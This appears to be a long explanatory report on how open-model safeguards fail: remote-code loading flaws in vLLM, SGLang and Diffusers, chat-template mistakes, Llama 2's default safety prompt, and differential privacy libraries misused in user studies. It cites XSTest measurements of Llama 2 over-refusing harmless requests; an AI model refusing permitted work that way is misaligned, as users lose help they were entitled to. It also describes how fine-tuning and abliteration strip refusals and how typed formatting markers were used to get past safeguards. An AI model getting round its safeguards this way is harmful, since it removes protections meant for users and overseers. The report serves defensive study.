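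Hugging Face shows warnings about remote code on its website, but Siddiq and colleagues found no inline warnings in the code snippets in model cards. Developers copy the snippet without the rest of the page, so a short comment above `trust_remote_code=True` would have included a warning in the code they copied.

Some example code turned the setting on unnecessarily. In *Unused `trust_remote_code` arg*, michaelfeil noted that one model's example code used it even though the repository had no custom code and Transformers had downloaded none. The reply confirmed that developers could remove it. In *Update README.md*, ArthurZ, a Hugging Face employee, proposed a change to another model's documentation, commenting "Let's remove trust remote code = true!", and a maintainer accepted it.

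Setting `trust_remote_code=True` for a model that doesn't need it has no immediate effect, so it is easy to leave in place. If the repository's owner later adds Python files, a program that loads the latest version may run them without a prompt. A developer who reuses a harmless example with a different model name can also give an unrelated repository permission to run code.

Developers sometimes turn the setting on to avoid the confirmation prompt. In *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run*, a contributor to llama.cpp, a project that makes software for running language models, added `trust_remote_code=True` to a script. The contributor explained that some models needed custom code and that the change avoided a request for confirmation. Users of the script would no longer see the prompt, whose default answer had been "no".

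Wrappers, libraries that call Transformers on a developer's behalf, can also fail to pass on the developer's choice. In *When I load model*, the user had set trust_remote_code to True but still got the prompt. In the log, the prompt appears after the weights have downloaded, while the program is loading the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model reads. The user had probably given permission for the model but not for the tokenizer.

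Other wrappers offered no suitable option. *deepsparse.TextGeneration doesn't accept trust_remote_code as an arg anymore* reports that a newer version of a text-generation tool dropped the argument. According to a reply in *How to use 'trust_remote_code=True' in case of locally downloaded gated model*, a contributor to Weaviate, a search database, added an environment variable to pass the setting on. In *How to deploy a Hugging Face model that requires trust_remote_code=True*, a developer using the search software OpenSearch asked whether it could load a model that requires the setting.

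These failures are frustrating but usually safe, because they block code that the developer meant to allow. They can still do harm indirectly if a developer, after several failed attempts, turns on `trust_remote_code` everywhere to find where it works.

### Libraries that ran code with the setting off

Some libraries made the opposite mistake and ran code that the developer had refused. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, had three such flaws in less than four months.

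NVD's *CVE-2025-66448*, published in December 2025, describes a vulnerability in vLLM. One of vLLM's configuration classes followed a model's auto_map entry and ran the code it referred to, even when the developer had explicitly set trust_remote_code to False. That code could come from a different repository, so inspecting the Python files in the model's own repository would not necessarily reveal it. vLLM fixed this in version 0.11.1.

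NVD's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) describes a broader flaw in vLLM. From version 0.10.1, vLLM loaded custom code while working out which model to start, without checking trust_remote_code, so the code ran before the server handled any requests. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw.

Two more vLLM files still had `trust_remote_code=True` written directly into them, according to OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), published in March. Each used the setting to load part of a particular model, regardless of the developer's choice. Earlier fixes had covered other parts of vLLM, so these two lines remained until version 0.18.0.

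A developer who had read the documentation, left trust_remote_code off, and upgraded promptly after the first two advisories could still have been exposed. They could find the setting, explain what it covered, and correctly predict what it was supposed to do, but they would have had to read vLLM's code for individual models to discover the remaining problem.

SGLang, another serving program, overrode a refusal less obviously. If Transformers returned a generic tokenizer, SGLang tried again with trust_remote_code set to True, without logging this. NVD's *CVE-2026-7669* lists versions up to 0.5.9 as affected and describes the flaw as difficult to exploit. The entry lists no fixed version and records that the maintainers did not respond to the report.

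LMDeploy versions up to 0.12.3 had `trust_remote_code` permanently on, and no patch was available when OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) appeared in June. A developer who knew that Transformers required permission to run remote code could easily have assumed that LMDeploy did too.

Transformers also had flaws of its own. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* describes one that affected LightGlue models. While Transformers loaded a nested part of the model, the publisher's configuration data in the repository could override the developer's `trust_remote_code=False`.

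A less serious flaw affected versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1. According to CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), the library saved a repository's custom text-generation script before checking whether the developer had agreed to it. Transformers still didn't run the script without permission, but a developer who had refused probably wouldn't expect to find the file on their machine.

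Diffusers had a similar problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reported three flaws that allowed a malicious repository to run code on any machine that loaded it. According to an entry in GitLab's advisory database, one kind of bypass was possible because Diffusers checked trust_remote_code only while downloading a model. If the model was already on the developer's machine, any custom components in that local copy ran even when the setting was False. The advisory lists version 0.38.0 as the fix.

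The word "remote" is particularly confusing when custom code is in a local folder. Downloading a stranger's code doesn't make it trustworthy, but a developer might reasonably think that files on a laptop are no longer remote. Until June 2026, Transformers' text-generation function treated any local folder as trusted, even one the developer had just downloaded from a stranger, although the library's main loading function already required permission for custom code in local folders. *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* then added the same requirement to the text-generation function.

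## System prompts, chat templates and fine-tuning in open language models

The safeguards described so far are mostly code or settings, so a developer can search for a name such as safe_mode. An open language model's safeguards are harder to locate because some are in the weights, some are in the text that a library puts around the user's message, and some exist only on the servers of the company that hosts the model.

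### What comes with the download

Anyone who downloads a chat model gets its trained refusals and usually a chat template. A few models have also come with a default system prompt, which applies when the developer doesn't write one. The download doesn't include a hosting company's filters or account monitoring.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. It reports that safety tools often duplicate one another and don't work together, so adding safeguards takes longer and costs more. This affects developers who use open models most, because most closed models already come with content filters or software that rewrites risky prompts. New uses also appear faster than tools to make them safe, and some laws require developers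 to control a system's inputs and outputs.

The paper by François and colleagues is an expert account based partly on a list from the AI Alliance, an industry group. It isn't a survey, so it can't show how many developers run into each obstacle. It argues that well-intentioned developers, careless use and premature deployment account for many of today's most pressing risks, a point often missed in debates about open models, which concentrate on people who intend harm. Its term "inappropriate deployments" covers cases where users are harmed because somebody misunderstood how a model behaves, among others. That would include harm from a chatbot whose developer assumed that a filter came with the weights.

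François and colleagues note that developers who control their own safety tools are less exposed to unexpected changes in a model. A hosting company can change its filters overnight, and its customers may find out only when the model's replies differ.

Developers usually replace a provider's filters with a separate filter model, or guard model, such as ShieldGemma or Llama Guard. They can also send text to a closed moderation service, such as Mistral's, and still run the main model themselves. Many guard models are fine-tuned language models. DynaGuard, for example, is derived from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. Such a guard model needs its input in the right format, as a chatbot does, so a formatting mistake can weaken either one.

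### One request in three setups

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot how to secretly read a neighbour's text messages. The developer's system prompt limits the chatbot to questions about orders and products.

On a hosted service, a filter may block a harmful question before it reaches the model. If the question gets through, the provider's software combines it with the developer's instructions in the format used in training, and the model will probably refuse to answer. Another filter can check the reply. If the same account sends hundreds of such questions, the provider can investigate.

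Now suppose the developer runs an open model on the shop's own computer and uses its chat template. The developer gives Transformers a list of two messages, with the roles "system" and "user". Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the apply_chat_template function turns this list into a single formatted sequence. The template puts markers around each message and can add one that opens the model's turn. The tokenizer then splits the text into units, and the model predicts what comes next. Its safety training included many refusals at this point in a conversation, so it will probably refuse here as well. If it doesn't, nothing checks the reply before the customer sees it.

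In the third setup, the developer skips the template and joins the instructions and the customer's question directly. The refusal training is still in the weights, but the input looks less like the conversations in that training. The model might still refuse, but it might also answer, or continue the text as if it came from a web forum and add several more questions. Nothing marks where the developer's instructions end and the customer's question begins, so the model is also less likely to follow the instruction to discuss only orders and products.

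The developer could easily miss the difference between the two local setups. Modern chat models often give sensible answers to plain text, and a few test questions about delivery times would probably work in both.

### Llama 2's default system prompt

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Hugging Face's *Add support for Llama 2* added support for it to Transformers on 18 July. The paper accompanying the model, *Llama 2* (2023), warned that Meta's testing had been only in English and couldn't cover every situation. It asked developers to do safety testing and tuning for their own applications before deploying them.

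Both Meta's example code and Transformers had a default system prompt for the chat models. The full wording is in Hugging Face's code for the Llama tokenizer. The prompt described the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and included the instruction to "Always answer as helpfully as possible, while being safe". Its other instructions were to avoid several kinds of content, including racist and illegal content, to explain when a question made no sense, and not to give false information. The default was presumably meant to protect developers who wrote no instructions of their own.

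Llama 2's default system prompt also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured this with *XSTest*, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. With the prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. Without it, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. The prompt therefore caused a large share of the false refusals, but the model's training also caused many.

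Meta's paper reported a far lower false refusal rate, about 0.05%. The blog post *llama we doing this again* called that figure absurd, and a commenter replied that it applied only to Meta's helpfulness dataset. The two measurements are compatible because few ordinary requests sound dangerous, while XSTest measures false refusals only on requests that do. A developer who expected a rate of 0.05% from a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, would have been badly misled.

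In August 2023, responding to complaints from users, Meta recommended removing the system prompt as the default. It cited overly broad instructions to be cautious as one cause of false refusals. It kept the prompt in its repository as an example for people who wanted to experiment, and said developers should still use safety classifiers to catch unsafe replies. Meta also changed its scripts to remove the model's special formatting markers from users' messages, because people had typed those markers to get around safeguards.

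This was a reasonable change, and Meta explained it clearly in its own repository. But many developers used Llama 2 through Transformers and had no reason to read that page. Hugging Face's *release notes* (2023) for version 4.32.0, published on 22 August, have a single line, "remove prompt and fix prefix finetuning", that seems to refer to the change. The line is in a list of well over a hundred items under "Bugfixes and improvements", and doesn't mention safety or identify the prompt. The notes also have a section on breaking changes, marked with rows of siren emojis, which covers a new default optimizer and a correction to some image models.

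A developer who upgraded and read only the breaking changes would have learned about the optimizer but not the missing prompt. If they discovered the missing prompt at all, it would probably have been because the chatbot refused less often. Few people would have investigated that, since fewer refusals look like an improvement.

Knowing the library version wasn't enough to tell whether a model received the default system prompt. A later copy of Hugging Face's tokenizer code has a setting called use_default_system_prompt, which is off by default, but a model's configuration file could turn it on. One repository's configuration had the setting on when Xenova updated the repository in *Add default chat template to tokenizer_config.json*. An older Hugging Face guide, *chat templating*, turned it off manually before showing how Llama 2's format worked. A developer therefore had to check the library,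 the model's files and their own code to know which instructions the model was getting.

In the thread *meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf weird responses, compared to the ones returned by the HF API*, a developer got worse answers from a local copy of Llama 2 than from Hugging Face's hosted version, and wondered whether the computer had too little memory. The reply pointed to `use_default_system_prompt` as a possible cause. It isn't clear that this setting was responsible, because the posted code also applied a strong penalty for repeated words, which could have produced strange answers by itself. Either way, the developer had suspected the hardware first, and nothing in the output indicated that the prompt might be involved.

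Two years later, Meta recommended system prompts for nearly the opposite purpose. *Suggested System Prompt*, a repost of Meta's guidance for Llama 4, says that a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and "preachy" language. Someone who assumed from Llama 2 that the official prompt made a model more cautious would have been wrong about Llama 4.

### A safety prompt that never runs

Hugging Face introduced chat templates in version 4.34.0 of Transformers. A template is a short program, usually stored in the tokenizer's configuration file. According to Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.34.0*, the feature was meant to save the format used in a model's training alongside the model, so that users could reproduce it exactly.

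Many existing models had no chat template, so Transformers used a default for each type of model. This "led to various issues", according to a reply in the forum thread *Chat_template is not set & throwing error*. Hugging Face then removed the defaults (*No more default chat templates*). From version 4.44, the library raised an error if a model had no template and the developer didn't supply one. Users discussed this change in *As of transformers v4.44, default chat template is no longer allowed*, a thread that includes a post by John6666 (2025).

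Raising an error was better than guessing the format, because a guessed format produces plausible text and gives the developer no sign that it may be wrong. An error makes the developer find out which format the model needs, though someone in a hurry may copy a template from a different model.

To prepare for the change, Hugging Face staff copied the default templates into individual repositories, and some of the copies for Llama-type models kept the text of the old safety prompt. Rocketknight1's *Add chat template now that we're deprecating default templates* includes the full prompt but places it after the condition "false == true", which can never hold, so the template never adds the prompt. Xenova proposed the same text for another repository in an automated pull request. The conversion seems to have replaced the name of the setting with its value, "false", and left the rest of the line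 unchanged.

A developer who searched this file for "harmful" or "unethical" would find the safety prompt, but could easily miss the condition attached to it because the template is written on one very long line. The most reliable way to check is to print the formatted text and look for the prompt there.

### How formats stop matching

A developer who uses a model's own template with the library it was written for will usually get the right format. Formatting errors often occur when someone converts the model, copies instructions from a web page, or connects two programs that both format the prompt.

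Converted models have caused this kind of confusion since Llama 2. In *Update prompt format* (mike-ravkine), a contributor proposed correcting the markers for the start and end of a text on a converted Llama 2 model's page to match Meta's code. The page's maintainer had already updated the rest, and asked whether the contributor had confirmed that the markers made any practical difference. Most developers have no easy way to answer that question. In another discussion, *Prompt template wrong in the description?*, a user quoted a format that included the entire default safety prompt. Anyone who copied the example would have restored the prompt, whether or not they knew that Meta had dropped it.

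Two programs can also format the same message. If both add markers, the model receives one set inside another, an arrangement that probably did not appear in its training data. Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer, can apply a model's template itself, but LiteLLM, a library that sends requests to many model services, had been formatting some prompts before passing them to Ollama. In March 2025, *fix(ollama/completions/transformation.py): pass prompt, untemplated o…* (krrishdholakia, 2025) changed LiteLLM to send those prompts unformatted.

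The official files can be wrong as well. Until version 4.43.0, one of Transformers' main functions for generating text left out the start marker for some models, and Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.43.0* says this hurt their performance. In *Update for correct tool use system prompt*, ricklamers reported that the system prompt produced by Llama 3.1's template might be incorrect. The template also put the list of tools, the outside functions that a model can call, in the user's message, and the same discussion includes a request to move it to the system prompt. That placement can affect what a model does if the model gives system messages priority, as gpt-oss is meant to.

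These mistakes may not produce an error message. A prompt with the wrong markers is still valid text, so it may not crash the program the way passing the wrong type of object to a function usually would. A tokenizer can convert almost any text into numbers, and a model can predict a continuation for any sequence of numbers from its vocabulary. Neither can check whether the input matches the format used in training.

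Corrections reach derivative models slowly, because people who fine-tune a model usually copy its tokenizer files. In 2026 a contributor found that a setting in 24 of Meta's Llama repositories, including some for its guard models, garbled the spacing of the models' output in every version of Transformers tested. In the proposed correction, *fix: set `clean_up_tokenization_spaces` to `false`*, the contributor warned that derivatives with the same setting would each need a separate fix. The setting is unrelated to safety, but a faulty chat template would spread the same way.

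It is hard to say how much a wrong format weakens refusals, because the effect depends on the model and on what is missing. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied a related problem by fine-tuning chat models on harmless tasks, including school mathematics and medical questions, and varying the prompt format in training and in use. The models stayed safer when they were fine-tuned without a safety prompt and then used with one. This goes against the usual advice to keep the two formats identical, so a developer who follows that advice can lose more of the safeguard than necessary.

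### Protections the developer has to rebuild

OpenAI's documents for gpt-oss are unusually direct about what the download lacks. The model card gives general advice to add safeguards and reports that gpt-oss generally did worse than o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models, in tests of whether a model follows the system message when a user's message conflicts with it. A developer who has relied on a system prompt to restrict a hosted model should therefore expect the same prompt to restrict gpt-oss less reliably.

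The card's most specific warning is that developers should not show users gpt-oss's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, without first filtering, moderating or summarizing it. OpenAI chose not to train the chain of thought to look acceptable, because a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning, which would make misbehaviour harder to detect. The chain of thought can therefore contain invented claims, as well as language that OpenAI's policies wouldn't allow in an answer.

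This makes correct formatting part of the safeguard. The model writes its reasoning and its final answer in separate channels, divided by markers, and the application has to display only the answer. A developer who prints all of the model's output will show users the reasoning, which OpenAI said to keep from them. The visible reasoning may even look like a feature, since several popular chatbots display some form of it.

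OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all put the responsibility on the developer. OpenAI's advice comes closest to a checklist because it identifies a particular kind of output and says what to do with it. Google DeepMind's advice for Gemma 4, released in 2026, and Meta's 2023 advice for Llama 2 are less specific.

Whether developers follow such advice depends partly on what happens if they don't. François and colleagues write that where regulation is missing or unsettled, fear for a company's reputation is often the main reason to add safeguards. They also suggest making the tools easier to use to encourage adoption. A small company would probably be quicker to use a guard model if the example code already called one than if the documentation only recommended it.

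### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals even when the developer formats every message correctly. It adjusts the weights to make the answers in the new data more likely. Those weights also produce refusals, and a set of polite customer-service conversations contains little that would preserve that behavior. If the reply in nearly every example starts by helping, the model may become more likely to start that way when it should refuse.

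Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and used GPT-4 to rate every reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The share of replies rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

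*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) summarizes several explanations from later research. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of a reply, so a small change there can undo it. The damage also seems to depend on how closely the new data resembles the data used in safety training. Some studies found that training on one narrow task changed a model's behaviour well beyond that task.

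Han and Takahashi also tested published models, which are closer to what a downstream developer would download. They compared public derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B with the original models on 15 benchmarks. The safety score is 100 minus the percentage of unsafe replies, averaged over five sets of harmful requests, so higher is better. A similar score covers requests for help with cyberattacks, and another measures how often a model accepts harmless requests. Three other language models classified the replies by majority vote.

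| Model | Purpose | Safety | Cyber safety | Accepts harmless requests | Safety note on card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pretrained only | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | Yes |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, using content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | No |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | No |
| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | Yes |
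| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | No |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | Yes |

The table shows percentage-point changes from the original chat model for eight of the twelve models that Han and Takahashi compared. The models in the last two rows are derived from Qwen3-1.7B, and the rest belong to the Llama family.

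The top row shows scores for the pretrained version of Llama 3.2, which developers get if they leave "Instruct" off the model name. These scores give an idea of how much worse the results are than with the Instruct version.

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that average includes the pretrained model and the one altered to remove refusals. Without those two, the average loss is about 3.3 points, and most of it comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO. That model's scores are close to the pretrained model's, and its name doesn't include "Instruct", so its creator may have started from the pretrained version. In that case, it never had Meta's refusals. The remaining five models lost only about 1.1 points on average.

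Sushi-Coder is a more convincing case of accidental loss. Its creator trained it to solve programming problems, apparently without intending to change its refusals, and its safety score fell by 13.5 points. It also became less willing to accept harmless requests. Qwen3-1.7B-FC scored much better than the original on safety but accepted far fewer harmless requests, so a developer might find it safe but nearly useless for some purposes.

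These results suggest that the effect of fine-tuning on refusals varies a great deal and that a model's stated purpose is a poor guide to it. They don't support a simple rule that fine-tuning destroys refusals. The sample is small, and Han and Takahashi chose it for variety from relatively well-documented models, so its averages don't describe derivatives in general. Abliterated's result is also a reason for caution, because its safety score fell by less than two points even though someone had altered the model specifically to stop it from refusing.

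The test conditions may explain part of this. Han and Takahashi gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests and closely resembled the default that Meta had dropped in 2023. They point out that the results don't estimate how each model behaves with its own template. A developer who deploys one of these models without a system prompt could well see more unsafe replies than the audit found.

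Looking inside the model doesn't help much either. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had shifted the internal pattern associated with refusals, and found that the shift was only weakly related to the overall change in benchmark scores. In Sushi-Coder, the pattern had hardly moved. To find out what fine-tuning did, a developer has to give the model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after, and compare the replies.

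### What derivatives report about safety

A developer who downloads someone else's fine-tuned model may want to know whether its creator made that comparison. They would naturally look in the README file, which serves as the model card on Hugging Face.

Han and Takahashi collected derivatives of several popular models, mostly from a January 2026 snapshot of the hub. They kept the README files that contained words related to fine-tuning or safety, and asked a language model whether each one documented the task, the training method, the dataset, and any safety-related intent or measures.

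| Original model | Derivatives | Describe the task | Mention safety | Share mentioning safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1,253 | 422 | 60 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 562 | 331 | 41 | 7.3% |
| gemma-3-1b | 324 | 197 | 36 | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 549 | 117 | 10 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,353 | 1,878 | 324 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 132 | 101 | 12 | 9.1% |

Of the 2,688 derivatives of the four smaller models, 147 (5.5%) mentioned safety, and about seven times as many described what the model was for. The language model that read the files was small and surely made mistakes, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

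The share that reports a new safety test must be even smaller, because the question was much broader. A README could count if it said that a person should supervise the model or that the training data included content-safety examples. Han and Takahashi's list of tested models has a "Yes" under safety notes for Abliterated, whose card describes how refusals were removed. The counts above probably include other models like it.

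A safety note isn't a reliable sign of a safer model. Among the Llama derivatives in the earlier table, Aegis-SFT-DPO has a note and lost 14.2 points, while Vikhr-Instruct has none and gained 6.2. The creator of a model without a note may also have tested it and not written about the tests.

If a derivative model's README doesn't cover refusals, a developer may assume that the model behaves like the original, whose card may report extensive testing. The developer cannot tell whether the derivative's creator may have known that those results no longer held, or may never have thought about refusals while training the model to solve programming puzzles.

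## Differential privacy libraries and what their users believe they do

Differential privacy is a safeguard for the people whose records go into a statistic or a model, and it works by adding random noise. Developers can't tell by looking at a number whether it has enough noise. They have no quick check like the one for a model's refusals, where a developer who suspects that fine-tuning has weakened them can send the model harmful requests and read the replies.

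We also have more direct evidence of how well people understand differential privacy libraries than we have for the other safeguards. Most of what we know about safe loading or chat templates comes from forum posts, code changes and one survey. For differential privacy, researchers gave people a library and a task, then watched their screens and listened to them think aloud.

### What the guarantee promises

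Suppose a company publishes the exact average income of 300 customers. Anyone who knows 299 of the incomes can work out the last one. Adding noise to the average prevents this, and differential privacy defines how much noise is enough:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

M is the whole procedure, including the added noise, that turns the data into a published result. D and D′ are neighbouring datasets, which differ in only one person's data. S is any set of possible results, such as all averages between 40,000 and 41,000. Pr is a probability over the random noise, and e is about 2.718. A smaller privacy-loss parameter ε (epsilon) gives a stronger privacy guarantee. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every S, so it also protects people with very unusual data.

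With ε = 1, the ratio e^ε is about 2.72. Suppose the published average has a 10% chance of falling in S, given what one customer, Maria, really earns. If she earned something else, that chance would be between about 3.7% and 27%, so the published number reveals little about her income. A second release from the same data, also at ε = 1, squares the limit on the ratio, raising it to about 7.39. Developers therefore keep a privacy budget, the total ε they will allow for one dataset.

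To choose the noise, a library needs the sensitivity, which is the most that one person can change the answer. If incomes lie between 0 and 300,000, one of the 300 customers can change the average by at most 300,000 / 300 = 1,000. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution with scale sensitivity / ε. With ε = 1, the scale is 1,000, so the published average is typically off by about 1,000.

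Without bounds on income, the sensitivity has no limit. The bounds also have to come from outside the data, because a maximum copied from the data depends on what the highest earner makes.

### Two designs for the same average

For *I inherently just trust that it works*, Song, Sarathy and colleagues (2024) interviewed five developers of open-source privacy libraries, then watched 17 data analysts calculate an average income with either Diffprivlib or OpenDP.

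IBM's Diffprivlib imitates familiar data-science tools such as NumPy. Its mean function requires only the data. By default, it sets ε to 1 and uses the lowest and highest values in the data as the bounds.

OpenDP, a community project led by Harvard, shows developers the steps of the privacy argument. The developer first declares how much one person can contribute to the dataset and how much privacy loss, ε, to allow. To release a mean income, for example, the code then clamps each income to a stated range, fixes the number of records, takes the mean, adds Laplace noise and releases the result.

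When a developer omits the bounds, Diffprivlib prints a "PrivacyLeakWarning" but still returns an answer. In the researchers' example, which used the numbers 10 to 15, the answer was about 12.49, close to the true mean of 12.5. OpenDP's mean function instead stops with a "TypeError" about two missing arguments, "size" and "bounds". The developer can't continue without them, but the message doesn't explain why they matter for privacy.

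The library developers disagreed about which approach was better. One accepted that Diffprivlib's approach might compromise the privacy guarantee, but thought it important for keeping newcomers interested. Another objected to that compromise but also saw a weakness in the strict design, because a data scientist who knows little about differential privacy may respond to the error by looking up the minimum and maximum in the data and typing them in.

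OpenDP would accept those bounds, since it can't check where they came from. The code would run without an error and probably look fine to a colleague reviewing it. Making bounds compulsory prevents developers from forgetting them, but developers can still choose them in a way that leaks information.

### What participants drew

To study analysts' mental models, or internal pictures of how a system works, Song and colleagues asked each analyst to pick a calculation and draw how a privacy library would carry it out on sensitive data. The analysts explained their drawings aloud and marked the parts they thought most vulnerable. They could revise their drawings after using the library.

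Six of the seven software developers in the group drew a simple chain of inputs and actions, with the library as a black box. Only two of those six drawings included choosing a privacy parameter or limiting sensitivity. One participant imagined doing an ordinary analysis and then adding the library's tools to make it private. That order is risky because someone who has already explored the data will find it hard to choose bounds without using what they saw.

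The other ten participants were graduate students doing research, four of them on differential privacy. Their drawings typically included a privacy budget, a choice of noise mechanism or limits on access to the data. Four drawings showed the analyst sending queries to the library and getting results back.

After the tasks, almost none of the experienced participants changed anything, but several of the less experienced ones added boxes and arrows to show that bounds matter.

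Drawings are useful for measuring comprehension because they can reveal a wrong idea that a quiz doesn't ask about. But a person may leave out something they understand because it didn't come to mind. The added boxes are also ambiguous, because someone who has just spent 15 minutes on error messages about bounds will remember that the library requires bounds, perhaps without knowing why.

### What participants did with warnings and errors

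The task sheet told participants to assume that incomes ranged from 0 to 300,000, but five of the nine people using Diffprivlib ran the calculation without bounds and triggered the warning. Two didn't notice it until a researcher pointed it out. Another participant thought that leaving out the bounds was fine when developing quickly, because the data's maximum was "probably a pretty decent bound to set". Using that maximum is excellent for accuracy, but it breaks the privacy guarantee because the bound comes from the data.

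Only three of the nine got the average right on their first attempt, and the other six realized their mistake only after the researchers prompted them. At work, usually nobody would prompt them. A plausible number from a privacy library function can give people false confidence, just as the name safe_mode did in Keras.

All eight OpenDP users calculated the average correctly on their first attempt, but they took a mean of 18.4 minutes and ran into 7.3 errors each, compared with 7.5 minutes and 1.5 errors for Diffprivlib users. Two needed a lot of help, none reached the second task, and one participant said they would already have given up. Their most common error came from mixing whole numbers with decimals, and fixing it would not help a developer understand privacy.

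The researchers assigned people to libraries by hand to balance experience, so the comparison wasn't randomized. Still, eight out of eight against three out of nine is a large gap, and the likely cause is that OpenDP users could not get an answer until they had supplied the missing information.

A second exercise tested whether participants could detect a fault in the library itself. They received two versions of the data, one with incomes over 45,000 removed and one with those incomes replaced by null values. Diffprivlib's nanmean function ignores nulls when it calculates the average but counts them when it calculates sensitivity, so it adds too little noise.

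If 100 of the 300 incomes are null, one person can move the average of the remaining 200 by 300,000 / 200 = 1,500, but nanmean adds noise for a sensitivity of 1,000. A developer who asked for ε = 1 therefore gets at best ε = 1.5.

None of the Diffprivlib users noticed this until they ran code that plotted the results of many repeated calculations. Two then looked at the library's source code, and the more experienced one found the cause. Other participants still trusted the function even after seeing the difference. Several participants valued open-source code because anyone can inspect it. Some felt reassured by the research papers cited in the documentation, but nobody opened one.

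One OpenDP user checked the noise by running the calculation repeatedly to see whether the answer varied enough. This is a natural way to test a random process and did no harm with mock data, but with real data each run uses more of the privacy budget. Ten runs at ε = 1 add up to ε = 10, which raises the limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of a result from a factor of 2.72 to about 22,000.

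### Finished tasks and broken guarantees

*Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners* (Ngong, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with more tools. The participants were 24 people in the United States, 12 experts in differential privacy and 12 novices. Six people used each of the four tools. They had an hour to calculate, for each weekday, the number of visits to a restaurant, the total time visitors spent there, and the average time.

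| Tool | Results | Times stuck | Times unstuck | Usability score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffprivlib | Everyone finished; all totals and averages wrong | 31 | 27 | 63.9 |
| Tumult Analytics | All finished work correct | 43 | 38 | 57.6 |
| PipelineDP | Most finished work correct | 54 | 38 | 54.5 |
| OpenDP | Finished counts correct; nobody finished the other tasks | 79 | 22 | 38.2 |

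Participants rated usability themselves on a standard questionnaire, and they gave the highest score to the tool with which all of them had broken the privacy guarantee. Someone choosing a library from a survey of user satisfaction would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

All six Diffprivlib users made the same kind of mistake. They summed the minutes with Pandas, a general data-analysis library, and used Diffprivlib only to add noise. Diffprivlib didn't receive the individual visits, so it couldn't check the sensitivity participants entered, and it printed no warning. If, for example, one visitor can stay for 60 minutes but the developer enters a sensitivity of 1, the real ε for that visitor is 60 times the intended one.

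Three of the six were experts, and some felt uneasy about the sensitivity they had chosen, but none corrected it. One expert looked up how many people visited more than once a day, found that few did, and set the sensitivity to 1. That approximation would be sensible in most data analysis, but a differential privacy guarantee has to cover those few people as well.

Participants took a short quiz on differential privacy before and after the tasks. The Diffprivlib group improved the most, from 15 to 20 correct answers out of 24, though a handout and tutorial from the researchers may account for much of the improvement. The group did better on the theory but failed to apply it, so quiz scores alone would have been a misleading measure of how well they understood the safeguard.

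Participants also disagreed about what the budget of ε = 1.2 meant. One expert considered it "maybe" somewhat strong, another wanted a much lower value, and a novice called the protection very strong. Researchers now study how to explain ε, and *SoK* (Bates, Ngong and colleagues, 2025) reviews that work alongside studies of the tools.

Tumult Analytics suggests that a library can be both strict and reasonably easy to use. It requires developers to set a budget but otherwise resembles Spark, a common tool for processing large datasets. *Evaluating the usability of differential privacy tools with data practitioners*, a page by the tool's maker, Tumult Labs, reports that 83% of Tumult users, or five out of six, completed all three tasks. However, Tumult handles only tabular data, and that balance may be harder to achieve in a library with a wider range of uses.

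Another approach is to put a graphical interface in front of the strict library. DP Wizard asks the user questions and then writes a notebook of OpenDP code. Dibia, Lu and colleagues tested it on 18 people, 12 of them non-experts, in *Can Graphical Tools Help Analysts Implement Differential Privacy?* All 18 finished four tasks within the session, including two that required editing the generated code. People using OpenDP alone did far worse in the earlier studies.

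Their understanding had improved much less. All 18 thought about ε, but only nine considered how many records one person could have in the data, and only five set that limit correctly. Setting it too low weakens the guarantee, while setting it too high only adds unnecessary noise. Just two considered the effect of repeated releases. After changing the code, four could tell whether the new analysis was correct.

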